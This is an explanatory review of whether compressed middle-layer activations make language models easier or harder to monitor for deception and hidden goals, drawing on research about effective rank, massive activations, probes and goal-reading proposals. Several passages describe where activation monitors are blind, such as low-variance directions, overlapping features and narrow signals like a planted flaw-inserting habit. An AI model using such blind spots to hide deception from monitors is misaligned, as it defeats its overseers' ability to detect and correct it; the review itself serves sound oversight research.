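# Do Low-Rank Bottlenecks in Middle Layers Make Oversight of Language Models Easier or Harder?

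## What do "low-rank bottleneck" and "oversight" mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes long lists of numbers as it turns input into output, and some safety researchers examine those numbers for signs that the model is deceiving its users or pursuing a goal that its output does not reveal. Several measurements suggest that, partway through the network, the numbers vary in far fewer ways than their count would allow. Researchers disagree about whether this compression makes the numbers easier or harder to interpret. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use a few terms loosely.

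### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds an update to the existing vector, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The running totals, one vector per token, are called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats the residual stream as a memory that all the layers share. After the last layer, the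 model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Qwen3-8B, the main model examined in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026), has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, or about 147,000 numbers per token. "Middle layers" means those between roughly 20% and 85% of a model's depth, a range taken from *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). In Qwen3-8B, these are about layers 8 to 30. Other studies draw the boundaries elsewhere.

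### Features, superposition and probes

Individually, the 4,096 numbers rarely mean anything, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's state that the activations encode, such as the language of a sentence or the falsity of a claim. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris", which suggests that the difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" represents "capital of".

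*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version, that all features are directions, has known counterexamples. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. There is plenty of support for the weak version, that some features are directions, but evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models, so nobody can assume in advance that "intends to deceive" is a direction.

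A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a model may need many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they stored more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active. The features' directions overlapped, an arrangement called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature also registers faintly along the directions of others.

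The standard tool for finding a feature is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products, and compares the total with a threshold. To build a probe for dishonesty, a researcher collects activations from answers already labelled honest or dishonest and uses an algorithm to find the weights that best separate the two groups. These weights form a vector, which is an estimate of the feature's direction.

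High probe accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the label, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that it does not show that the model uses the information. Nor does low accuracy show that the information is missing. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that had to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes that had to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. The activations did encode the board, in terms that the researchers had not at first thought to try. Even when a model stores a feature, a probe may not be able to read it accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formalizes this distinction by treating linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions. A feature can have its own direction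 while a weighted sum still recovers it imprecisely, because other features share the space.

### Rank, effective rank and intrinsic dimension

The activations of many thousands of tokens at one layer can be pictured as a cloud of points. The rank of the cloud is the number of independent directions needed to reach every point. If all the points lie on a tabletop and their positions are measured from a corner of the table, the rank is two, although the room has three dimensions. A single point above the table raises the rank to three. Real activations always contain such stray points, so their exact rank is nearly always as high as it can be and not very informative.

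Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced in 2007, discounts the dust. Choose perpendicular directions so that the first captures as much of the cloud's variance (its squared spread) as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Write pᵢ for the share of the total variance that falls along direction i. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

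The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are distributed. The effective rank is 1 when one direction has a 100% share, and d when d directions have equal shares. A ball-shaped cloud in three dimensions therefore has an effective rank of 3, while a cloud shaped like a knitting needle has one barely above 1. Four directions with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an effective rank of about 1.2.

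Published figures are comparable only if the shares were calculated the same way. Roy and Vetterli took shares of the spread itself, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) use shares of the squared spread. For a flat cloud three times as long as it is wide, the original formula gives 1.75 and the squared version gives 1.38.

Effective rank measures how variance is distributed across a layer's directions, not how much information the layer holds. Suppose that in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, one direction carries 90% of the variance and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other 4,095. The effective rank is about 3.2, but all 4,096 directions are in use. A probe can detect a feature along any of them if the feature stands out from whatever else varies in that direction.

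Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that the cloud forms, even if that surface bends. A coiled spring extends in three dimensions, so its rank is three, but its intrinsic dimension is one because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) contrasts linear methods, which fit a flat subspace to the data, with nonlinear methods, which allow a curved surface and infer its dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. These distances indicate the dimension because doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside it on a thread and quadruples it on a sheet.

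The two measures can differ in practice. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compared models of increasing width and found that intrinsic dimension stayed flat, while the number of linear directions needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the width. So a few weighted sums may not capture what is in a layer, even if its intrinsic dimension is small.

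Estimates of intrinsic dimension are also fragile. Osman and colleagues found that nouns appeared to occupy a higher-dimensional region than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the order reversed when they matched the two samples at 25 distinct words each. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that, under standard mathematical conditions, the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The usual estimators show it rising in the early layers, so they must be measuring something other than the true dimension.

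### Three things called a bottleneck

The word "bottleneck" suggests a narrow passage, and researchers apply it to at least three different kinds of narrowness.

A spectral bottleneck is a layer whose activations have low effective rank even though the layer is wide. It is an unplanned property that researchers find by measuring a trained model. The best-known case is the compression valley, a drop in the entropy of activations in the middle layers of many language models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the drop to massive activations, which are extremely large vectors that appear on one token, usually the first, and hardly depend on the input.

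An architectural bottleneck is a layer designed with fewer dimensions than its neighbours. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models whose layers narrow until three quarters of the way through and then widen again. At the narrowest point, the width is 30% of that of an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. A narrow layer leaves some coordinates unused, and these bypass it and return later.

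A sparse code is a representation in which only a few directions are active at a time. Which ones are active changes from input to input, and all of them together may span the whole space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such a code. Its method, the J-lens, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to output that token. There are more of these directions than dimensions, but no more than about 25 are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of an activation's variance.

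Each of these can occur without the others. If each token activates exactly one of a layer's 4,096 perpendicular directions, and all the directions are activated equally often and equally strongly, the code is as sparse as possible, but the effective rank is 4,096, the maximum. One massive activation can push the effective rank close to 1 even though the other tokens vary as much as before. For built-in narrowness, Wu and colleagues found that the residual stream in the middle layers had *higher* entropy in their narrowed model than in the constant-width one.

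Much of the argument about oversight conflates these senses. The low effective rank in a compression valley does not by itself show that a model's intentions must sit in a few directions, which is a claim about a sparse code. It also does not show that the layer has run out of room for features, which would follow if the layer had fewer dimensions available, as in an architectural bottleneck. Both conclusions have been drawn from the same valley.

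### What oversight covers, and when it is easier

Oversight here means reading a model's activations to detect deception, harmful intent or hidden goals. A system that does this is called a monitor, as is a system that reads the model's answers, its actions or the reasoning it writes before answering. Text monitors do not need access to the model's internals, but they cannot distinguish between two cases in which the text is the same.

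Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built such a case. They took two models, only one of which had been trained to have a particular hidden goal, and had both deny having it. The transcripts had the same structure, but only one denial was a lie. A probe on the activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The probe was a small transformer reading many layers and tokens, so it was more elaborate than a linear probe. Its target was statements that the model believes to be false, which is narrower than deception in the everyday sense. This definition excludes statements that are misleading but true, and harmful plans about which the model states nothing untrue.

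"Easier" can mean four things, and a bottleneck might help with one while hurting another.

- **Fewer places to look.** Whoever builds a monitor has to choose layers, tokens and directions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth and all the tokens of the final exchange. If compression gathered the evidence in one known spot, the search would shrink.

- **Fewer labelled examples.** Their training set held 163,016 transcripts. Labels are cheap when the transcript itself contradicts the answer, and expensive for hidden goals, where someone has to know what the model learned in training. A probe with fewer dimensions to weigh has fewer weights to fit and can generally make do with less data.

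- **Higher detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.** Plain accuracy is a poor yardstick for rare events. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. The useful figure is the share of deceptive answers that a monitor catches when its threshold lets it flag, say, 1% of honest ones. Even that rate means about a hundred false alarms for each real case.

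- **Less that escapes the reading.** Evidence may lie outside the directions that a monitor covers, or take a curved form that a weighted sum misses. A monitor that keeps only the ten directions with the most variance is cheap to search and cheap to train, and blind to everything else.

Two arguments about compression reach opposite conclusions on these criteria. The first builds on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which argues that a model that works through several steps before it outputs a token has to represent the intermediate results somewhere, and that the residual stream is the channel between layers. An intention that shapes later output should therefore appear in the stream too. If the stream has few effective dimensions in the middle layers, the intention can appear in only a few directions, so a monitor has little to search.

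The opposing argument is based on superposition. Reducing a layer's dimensions does not reduce the number of features the model has to represent, so the features' directions overlap more. A probe for deceptive intent would then also respond to fiction, role-play or an innocent discussion of lying, and raising its threshold to avoid these false positives would make it miss more real deception.

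## Are the middle layers of language models really low-rank?

Both arguments about oversight assume that activations in the middle layers have few effective dimensions. In many models, the effective rank of these activations falls close to 1 when computed over all the tokens of a prompt, but a single token causes most of that fall. Several measures that give this token less weight show no narrowing in the middle layers.

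### How one token produces the valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. At every layer, they put each prompt's activations in a table with one row per token and computed the entropy of the variance shares. They did not subtract the average activation first, so "variance" here means squared length. Within the first few layers, the length of the first token's activation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy collapsed at the same point. Entropy stayed low through the middle layers and recovered near the end, where the other tokens' activations grew until the first token's was less than ten times as long as theirs. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's activation had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, averaged across models.

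Gemma 7B reaches the same state differently. Its first token's activation has a large norm from the start, and the other tokens' norms shrink. The entropy still falls, which suggests that the drop depends on the ratio between the first token's norm and the others.

A short theorem explains why. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Finally, let σ₁² be the largest amount of squared length that any single direction can capture. Then

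σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof takes one step. The best direction captures at least as much as the first token's own direction, which captures all of M and the fraction α of R. Dividing by the total, M + R, and writing c for the ratio M/R gives a lower bound on the top direction's share:

p₁ ≥ p, where p = (c + α)/(c + 1).

As c grows, this bound approaches 1 whatever the other tokens do. It also caps the entropy H:

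H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1),

where r is the number of independent directions in the table. The last term is the most entropy that the remaining share could contribute, which it does when it is spread evenly. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the measured entropy almost coincides with this cap.

To test the cause, the researchers deleted what the feedforward block in Llama 3 8B's first layer adds to the first token. The token's norm then stayed at most twice that of the other tokens, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the norm grows in several stages, and the drop in entropy disappeared only when the researchers deleted all the stages.

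How much concentration remains at an entropy of 0.5 after the intervention depends on the unit. The paper labels its curves as normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1, but quotes the values in bits. If the values are normalized, the intervention raises the effective rank of a 100-token prompt from about 1.1 to 10. If they are in bits, the effective rank rises only from about 1.01 to 1.4, and the other tokens would be quite concentrated even without the first one.

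*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the long vector to one or two early blocks that write extreme values into a few coordinates. A few late blocks cancel these values by writing them again with the opposite sign. In between, the values persist because every layer only adds to the residual stream. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers, so they are present throughout the middle of the model.

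In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the length and direction of the long vector in Qwen3-4B hardly changed between prompts from different tasks, or between the layers that follow its appearance. Sun and colleagues describe such vectors as implicit parameters of the model, because they act like constants learned in training. Sun and colleagues also found that changes to a model's design can suppress massive activations without making it worse at predicting text. If the valley comes from these activations, a model does not need the valley to work well.

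### What the valley leaves open about the other tokens

A small example shows how little the effective rank depends on the tokens that carry content. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose activations are all at right angles to one another. Ninety-nine have norm 1, and one has norm 1,000. That one token contributes 1,000,000 of the total squared norm of 1,000,099, or 99.99%. The effective rank is about 1.001 with that token included and 99 without it.

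Suppose instead that the 99 ordinary tokens have collapsed, so that they all point in the same direction. The effective rank of the whole prompt is then 1.0010, compared with 1.0015 when they were spread as widely as possible. This difference is too small to see on a published curve. Wu and colleagues treat near-zero entropy in the middle layers of an ordinary model as a sign that the token representations have collapsed, but entropy computed over all tokens cannot establish that.

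In the models that Sun and colleagues studied, each attention and feedforward block first rescales every token's activation to the same length, so the model's own components don't work with the lopsided version either. After rescaling, the activations of the 100 tokens in the example have an effective rank of 100.

The closest thing to a direct check is to leave the first token out of the calculation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, collected activations from the middle layer of ten models as they processed Wikipedia articles. This time the average was subtracted, but the top direction still carried between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduced that share from 97% to 3%. The effective rank is at least 1 divided by the largest share, so it rose from below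 1.5 to at least 33.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same omission changed almost nothing, and the top direction kept 99.7% of the variance. Delisle and Tan connect this to where massive activations occur, since the omission has a large effect in models that have them mainly on the first token. A few massive activations on other tokens would be enough to keep one direction dominant, because one token of norm 1,000 among 100,000 tokens of norm 1 still accounts for 91% of the total squared length. A fair test in Qwen would therefore have to leave out every token with an extreme norm, whatever its position. These results also cover only one layer per model, so they describe the bottom of the valley but not the layers on either side.

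### Token covariance maps

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measures the valley using a token covariance map, a square table with one row and one column for each token in the prompt. Each cell records how much the activations at two positions vary together once the prompt's average activation has been subtracted. The table's effective rank measures compression, and its blocks show how strongly parts of the prompt, such as a question and one of its possible answers, are related at a given layer.

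Across 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank fell and then rose in 99.97% of cases. In the late layers, the blocks that link the context and the answer options became stronger, a pattern that Eliasof calls "compress-then-compare". "Middle" is a loose description because most curves had only five sampled depths, three of them interior. The minimum in Qwen2.5-7B also lies about 11% of the way through the model, before the range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the middle layers.

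Eliasof also repeated the calculation after scaling all tokens to equal length, and an interior minimum remained in 91% of cases. The order of the steps weakens this as evidence that the minimum does not depend on one long token, because the average, which included the first token, was subtracted before the scaling. In the 100-token example, the average activation has a component of 10 along the long token's direction. Subtracting it gives every ordinary token a component of −10 along that direction, ten times the token's original length. After scaling, 99% of the total squared length still lies along that direction, and the effective rank is 1.1.

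Two of Eliasof's other results fit the idea that the minimum has little to do with content. Replacing the answer options with placeholder text barely moved the compressed region. Asking the model to inspect the options instead of choosing an answer did not move the minimum.

The activations of ordinary tokens at the narrowest layer still carry information that affects the answer. Eliasof took pairs of prompts that differed in one answer option and, at the bottleneck, copied only that option's activations from one prompt into the other. The model then switched to the copied option in about one case in ten.

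### Measures that show a different profile

Estimates of intrinsic dimension give a low number too, but one that peaks in the middle layers. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applied an estimator called TWO-NN to six models that were 768 to 2,048 numbers wide. For each activation, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. The more dimensions there are, the closer this ratio tends to be to 1. With n activations and ratios μᵢ, the estimate is

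dimension = n / Σ log μᵢ.

If the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, the estimate is about 20. Mabrok's peak estimates ranged from 19.2 in GPT-2 to 22.1 in Pythia-1B and hardly rose with model width. A second estimator gave peaks of 23 to 30 and values of 11 to 17 at the last layer.

Both this study and Delisle and Tan's include GPT-2. In its middle layer, a single direction carries 97% of the variance, while the intrinsic dimension is near its highest. These results are compatible because one long vector can dominate the variance, but among Mabrok's roughly 1,800 vectors per layer, it contributes only one ratio to the sum used to estimate intrinsic dimension.

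The estimate of 20 should also be treated with caution. By Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, the true dimension cannot rise towards the middle layers, even if the estimates do. Very short vectors can also inflate estimates of intrinsic dimension, just as very long ones lower effective rank. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) examined the vectors that GPT-2 assigns to tokens before its first layer. The median estimate was 52, and 22% of tokens were above 300. After the shortest tenth of the vectors were removed, the median was 24 and no token exceeded 300.

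Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured effective rank across the layers of eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. It rose over roughly the first 20% of the layers, held steady for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%. This is nearly the reverse of Eliasof's curve, although both studies include Qwen2.5 models. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different data. Eliasof analysed one prompt at a time, while Lombardo and colleagues used batches of web pages, code and scientific papers.

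Keys and values are vectors that attention blocks compute from each token and use to look up its information when processing later tokens. *KV-CoRE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured their effective rank over whole datasets as a fraction of the maximum possible. This fraction was often higher in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. In Qwen3-4B, whose keys and values each have 1,024 dimensions per layer, it averaged about 0.43 for keys and 0.72 for values, or roughly 440 and 740 directions. The keys of LLaMA-2-7B were an exception, scoring between 0.02 and 0.27 on the same English datasets.

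Two differences from the valley studies help explain these high figures. Models compute keys and values after rescaling, so the long token no longer dominates. Chen and colleagues also took shares of the spread instead of its square, which alone would raise the effective rank in the 100-token example from 1.001 to about 2.

The strongest sign that the middle layers are really low-rank comes from a single token position. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) examined the "decision token" in chat versions of Llama-3.1 and OLMo, which is the token used to measure whether the model will refuse a request. It used the participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², which, like effective rank, equals d when d directions have equal shares. In Llama-3.1 the ratio was between 10 and 14, even though the model's massive activation does not occur at that position. This matters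 for oversight because a monitor could well be placed there. However, the ratio was measured on one collection of prompts. Similar requests produce activations that differ in few ways, so a more varied collection could give a higher ratio.

### Low rank within one text, high rank across many

The figures for keys seem to conflict with a result about attention scores. In an attention head, every token has a query and a key, and the product of one token's query with another's key is a score that determines how much the first token draws on the second. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, computed these scores in five models for 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. In the typical head, 2 to 11 components accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores. Lee also analysed the weights that produce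 the scores, without any text, and needed 38 to 75 components out of 64 or 128 to account for 90%.

Lee concludes that each text uses a few directions and that these change from one context to the next, while the weights keep nearly all directions available. The change between contexts is an inference, because the same pair of numbers would result if every text used the same few directions and left the rest unused. Comparing the directions used by Darwin with those used by the Bible would settle this, but the published comparison is between the texts and the weights. The results of Chen and colleagues give Lee's reading some indirect support. If all texts shared a handful of directions, the keys of a whole dataset probably would not fill hundreds, though keys and scores are different quantities.

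The difference between rank per context and rank over all contexts is critical for a monitor. Suppose that each of 100 conversations fills ten directions and that no two conversations share any. The rank is then 10 within each conversation and 1,000 over all of them. A monitor built for the ten directions of one conversation would detect nothing in the others.

A monitor that uses one fixed direction can still work if the feature it targets has the same direction in every conversation. But low rank within each conversation doesn't make that direction easier to find. The developer has to search the space that all conversations span together, and needs labelled examples from many kinds of conversation to check that the direction holds. Alternatively, the developer could recompute the directions for each conversation, as Lee recommends for compressing a model's stored keys. Compression only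 requires directions that preserve the attention scores, though, while monitoring also requires knowing what the directions mean, and newly computed directions have no labels.

Lee's result is about attention scores, and the residual stream, which most monitors read, may behave differently. A property can also be easy to read from a layer without the layer being low-rank. Lombardo and colleagues note that 3% to 10% of the dimensions are enough to read a model's next-token prediction from an intermediate layer, but that this does not make the activations themselves low-rank. The directions that matter for their readout also change with depth.

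### Why a large share of variance does not mean importance

A direction's share of variance is a poor guide to whether it matters, to the model or to a monitor.

Part of the reason is that the variance of an on-off feature depends on how often it is on. Suppose a feature for deceptive intent is active on one token in 10,000 and, when active, moves the activation by 10 units along a direction where other activity has a standard deviation of 1. The feature adds only 0.01 to a variance of 1, but on those tokens it is ten standard deviations above the background, and a probe would detect it easily.

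The massive activation is the opposite case, with nearly all of the variance and nearly no information about the text. Delisle and Tan show how it misleads researchers who use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers commonly grade them by the share of variance that they reproduce. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top direction. If the top direction has share w₁ and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the error on everything else is larger than the reported error by a factor of

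1/(1 − w₁),

which is about 890 in this model. A monitor built on such an autoencoder could have an excellent score and still miss a third of the variation that distinguishes one text from another.

Experiments that alter activations confirm that models use low-variance directions. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof kept only the strongest quarter of the patterns in the token covariance map at the bottleneck. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 7 percentage points, even though the discarded patterns were by construction those with the least variance. Lee reports something similar for attention. The top ten components preserve at least 90% of the variance in a typical head's scores, but when Lee recomputed attention from those ten alone, roughly 16% to 23% of the attention weight moved to different tokens.

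The table sets out what each measure can tell someone who is building a monitor.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | Relevance to a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over all tokens of a prompt (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | How evenly squared length is spread over directions | Collapses in the middle layers when the first token's norm grows 1,000- to 10,000-fold | Very little: the long token hardly depends on the text |
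| Top direction's share without the first position (Delisle and Tan) | Variance along one direction in the middle layer | Falls from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B; stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B | Content in Llama spreads over at least 33 directions; unresolved in Qwen |
| Token covariance map (Eliasof) | How activations at different positions vary together | Effective rank has an interior minimum in 14 models | Content at the minimum still affects the answer |
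| Intrinsic dimension (Mabrok) | Coordinates needed locally on a possibly curved surface | Peaks of about 19 to 22 in the middle layers | Nearby activations differ in few ways, but a fixed set of 20 directions need not capture them |
| Effective rank of activations over mixed text (Lombardo and colleagues) | Directions that carry most of the variance | Rises early, holds steady, falls late | No sign of a special narrow layer to watch |
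| Effective rank of keys and values (Chen and colleagues) | Directions used over a whole dataset | Often highest in the middle layers | Across many texts, the space to search is large |
| Rank of attention scores (Lee) | Components needed within one text | 2 to 11 for 90% of the variance | Helps a fixed monitor only if the directions stay the same between texts |
| Participation ratio at the decision token (*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*) | Directions used at one position over many prompts | About 10 to 14 in Llama-3.1 | A promising place to read, if the figure holds for more varied prompts |

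## Why might a bottleneck make intentions easier to read?

Several arguments suggest that a model's intentions should be readable in its middle layers. They depend on compression to different degrees, and some would hold equally well in a layer that uses all of its dimensions.

### Every influence on the output crosses every layer

Information theory gives an exact form to the argument that an intention must appear in the residual stream if it shapes later output. The layers after layer L can use only what the activations there, taken over all token positions, contain, so

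I(intention; output) ≤ I(intention; activations at layer L).

A cut is a set of activations that every path from input to output passes through, and a smaller cut leaves a monitor less to search. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the activations at one layer of Qwen3-8B consist of about 4.1 million numbers. If each token's activation varied in only ten directions, and the monitor's developer knew which ten, the monitor would need to search only 10,000 numbers.

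The guarantee does not hold if the monitor reads only some of these activations. Attention blocks above layer L can retrieve information from any earlier token, so a monitor that reads only the latest token may miss information those blocks will use. Blocks below layer L can pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the monitor must also read the activations at each new token as the model generates text. In Wu and colleagues' narrowed network, the monitor must also read the coordinates that bypass the narrow layers.

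In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) prove that, at the corresponding cut between past and future text, a prompt can affect what follows only through the keys and values stored at every layer and the last token's final activation. This cut is large because a model with 36 layers and 1,024 dimensions each for keys and values stores about 74,000 numbers per token, and one narrow layer in the middle hardly reduces that.

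### Information can be present and still hard to read

The inequality guarantees that the information is present at a cut, but a probe may not be able to extract it. The prompt, for example, is also a cut. Together with the weights, it determines everything about the model's behaviour except the random choice of tokens, but nobody can find a hidden goal by taking a weighted sum of the prompt's words.

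Activations contain far more than intentions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models map different inputs to different activations. They ran billions of tests on six models without finding two inputs that produced the same activations, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from hidden activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions, so its last-layer activations match only one possible text. Since the model computes its last layer from its middle layers, the middle layers must determine the text too. Yet Delisle and Tan found that nearly all of the variance in one of these middle layers lies along one direction.

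A low-rank representation can still hold a lot of information, because a single number can carry many bits. Suppose a model stores four yes-or-no features as the binary digits of one number between 0 and 15. This representation has rank one and loses no information. A probe that applies a single threshold can read the first digit by testing whether the number is at least 8. It cannot read the last digit, because no single threshold separates odd numbers from even ones. A threshold can produce only 32 of the 65,536 ways to label the sixteen numbers "yes" or "no".

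Rank limits what a linear probe can read. If activations lie in r dimensions, every weighted sum of them is a combination of r basic ones. This limit may explain why a model would use more dimensions for a concept than the concept strictly needs. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses that question with the working hypothesis that models arrange their activations so that later layers can compute many functions of a concept by linear projection. Suppose a model represents its confidence z as a position on a straight line. A linear probe can then detect high confidence but not middling confidence. If the model bends the line into a curve with coordinates z and z², a weighted sum of the two can pick out the middle. A bottleneck that flattened the curve back into a line would preserve all the information about z, but a linear probe could no longer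 detect middling confidence.

### Many readers favour one direction

A better reason to expect a readable form is that many of a model's components may use the same intermediate result. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan. When a model reads his name, it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before the later text shows which ones are needed. Many later circuits (groups of components that perform one step of a computation) might need "basketball", and many other names lead to the same concept. The *Review* argues that it is efficient for each layer to represent the concept with one consistent direction, much as programmers give the parts of a program a common interface.

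The same source suggests how training might settle on that direction. Any direction would work as long as all the circuits used it. Each training example adjusts only a few circuits and may shift the direction they use arbitrarily. Over many examples, the arbitrary shifts cancel out, while any consistent shift towards the direction that makes the model output the word accumulates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives experimental evidence for such a shared format.

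The argument applies better to broad intentions than to narrow ones. A plan to sabotage a code review would affect which bugs the model reports, how it words its comments and what it writes in its reasoning, so many circuits would have to read it. A habit of inserting a particular flaw whenever a certain phrase appears could involve just one circuit that writes a signal and another that reads it. The *Review* makes an exception for concepts passed between only two circuits, which need not use the shared direction, so a probe trained on broad dishonesty could miss this habit.

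Reasoning experiments give the argument mixed support. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solve 256 nested true-or-false expressions step by step, with each step combining two earlier results, and examined activations at layer 20. The directions that separated "true" from "false" for the two inputs stayed much the same across steps, as expected if the model used a shared format. But the direction for a step's own answer changed from step to step, and changed again when the model later recalled that answer. If intentions behave like these answers, a probe trained on the moment when a model forms a plan may fail when the model carries it out.

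All of this depends on how many circuits write and read the concept, not on low rank, and a wide layer could hold a shared direction just as well. A narrow layer might strengthen the pressure to share, because separate copies of a concept would take up scarce room, but the same scarcity would also push unrelated features together.

### A slot for the goal

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a more specific version of the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and finds ways to achieve it, and that the AI has internal concepts that match human ones. Someone with good enough tools could then find the search process and set its input to a goal of their choosing. The proposal is about setting the AI's goal, but if developers can write to that input, a monitor could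 also read it.

Wentworth argues that people work this way, using the same general ability for each new task, and cites a colleague whose tasks over two years ranged from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to moderating online debates.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that AI systems would be built around such a search. A model with limited computing power can compare only so many plans, perhaps ten or a million, so its choice depends mostly on which plans it thinks of. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb and endgame tables designed for winning. Most of these would be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible. The goal of such a system is built into many of its parts, so reading the slot would reveal only part of what drives its behaviour.

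Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. Shah eventually accepted that a learned program could have the proposed structure, but still expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training tasks.

Wentworth expects the search process to call itself on subproblems, so only the outermost call contains the final goal. A monitor that read the slot at a random moment would mostly find subgoals such as "locate the configuration file", which look the same whether or not the final goal is harmless.

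### Small summaries between distant parts

Wentworth has also argued that distant parts of a system usually affect one another through small summaries. In the standard example, a gas at equilibrium, each region contains an enormous number of molecules, but an observer who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about one region from the details of another.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a precise version. A variable *mediates* between two observations if the observations are independent once its value is known. It is *redundant* if either observation alone determines it. Temperature meets both conditions, so they call it a natural latent. Their central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable, because both observations contain the redundant information, and whatever they share must have passed through the mediator.

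The theorem applies directly to a language model. Suppose a developer independently samples two continuations of the same prompt. Everything the continuations have in common comes from the prompt's stored activations, so those activations mediate between them. If an intention can be recognized from each continuation alone, the stored activations must determine it.

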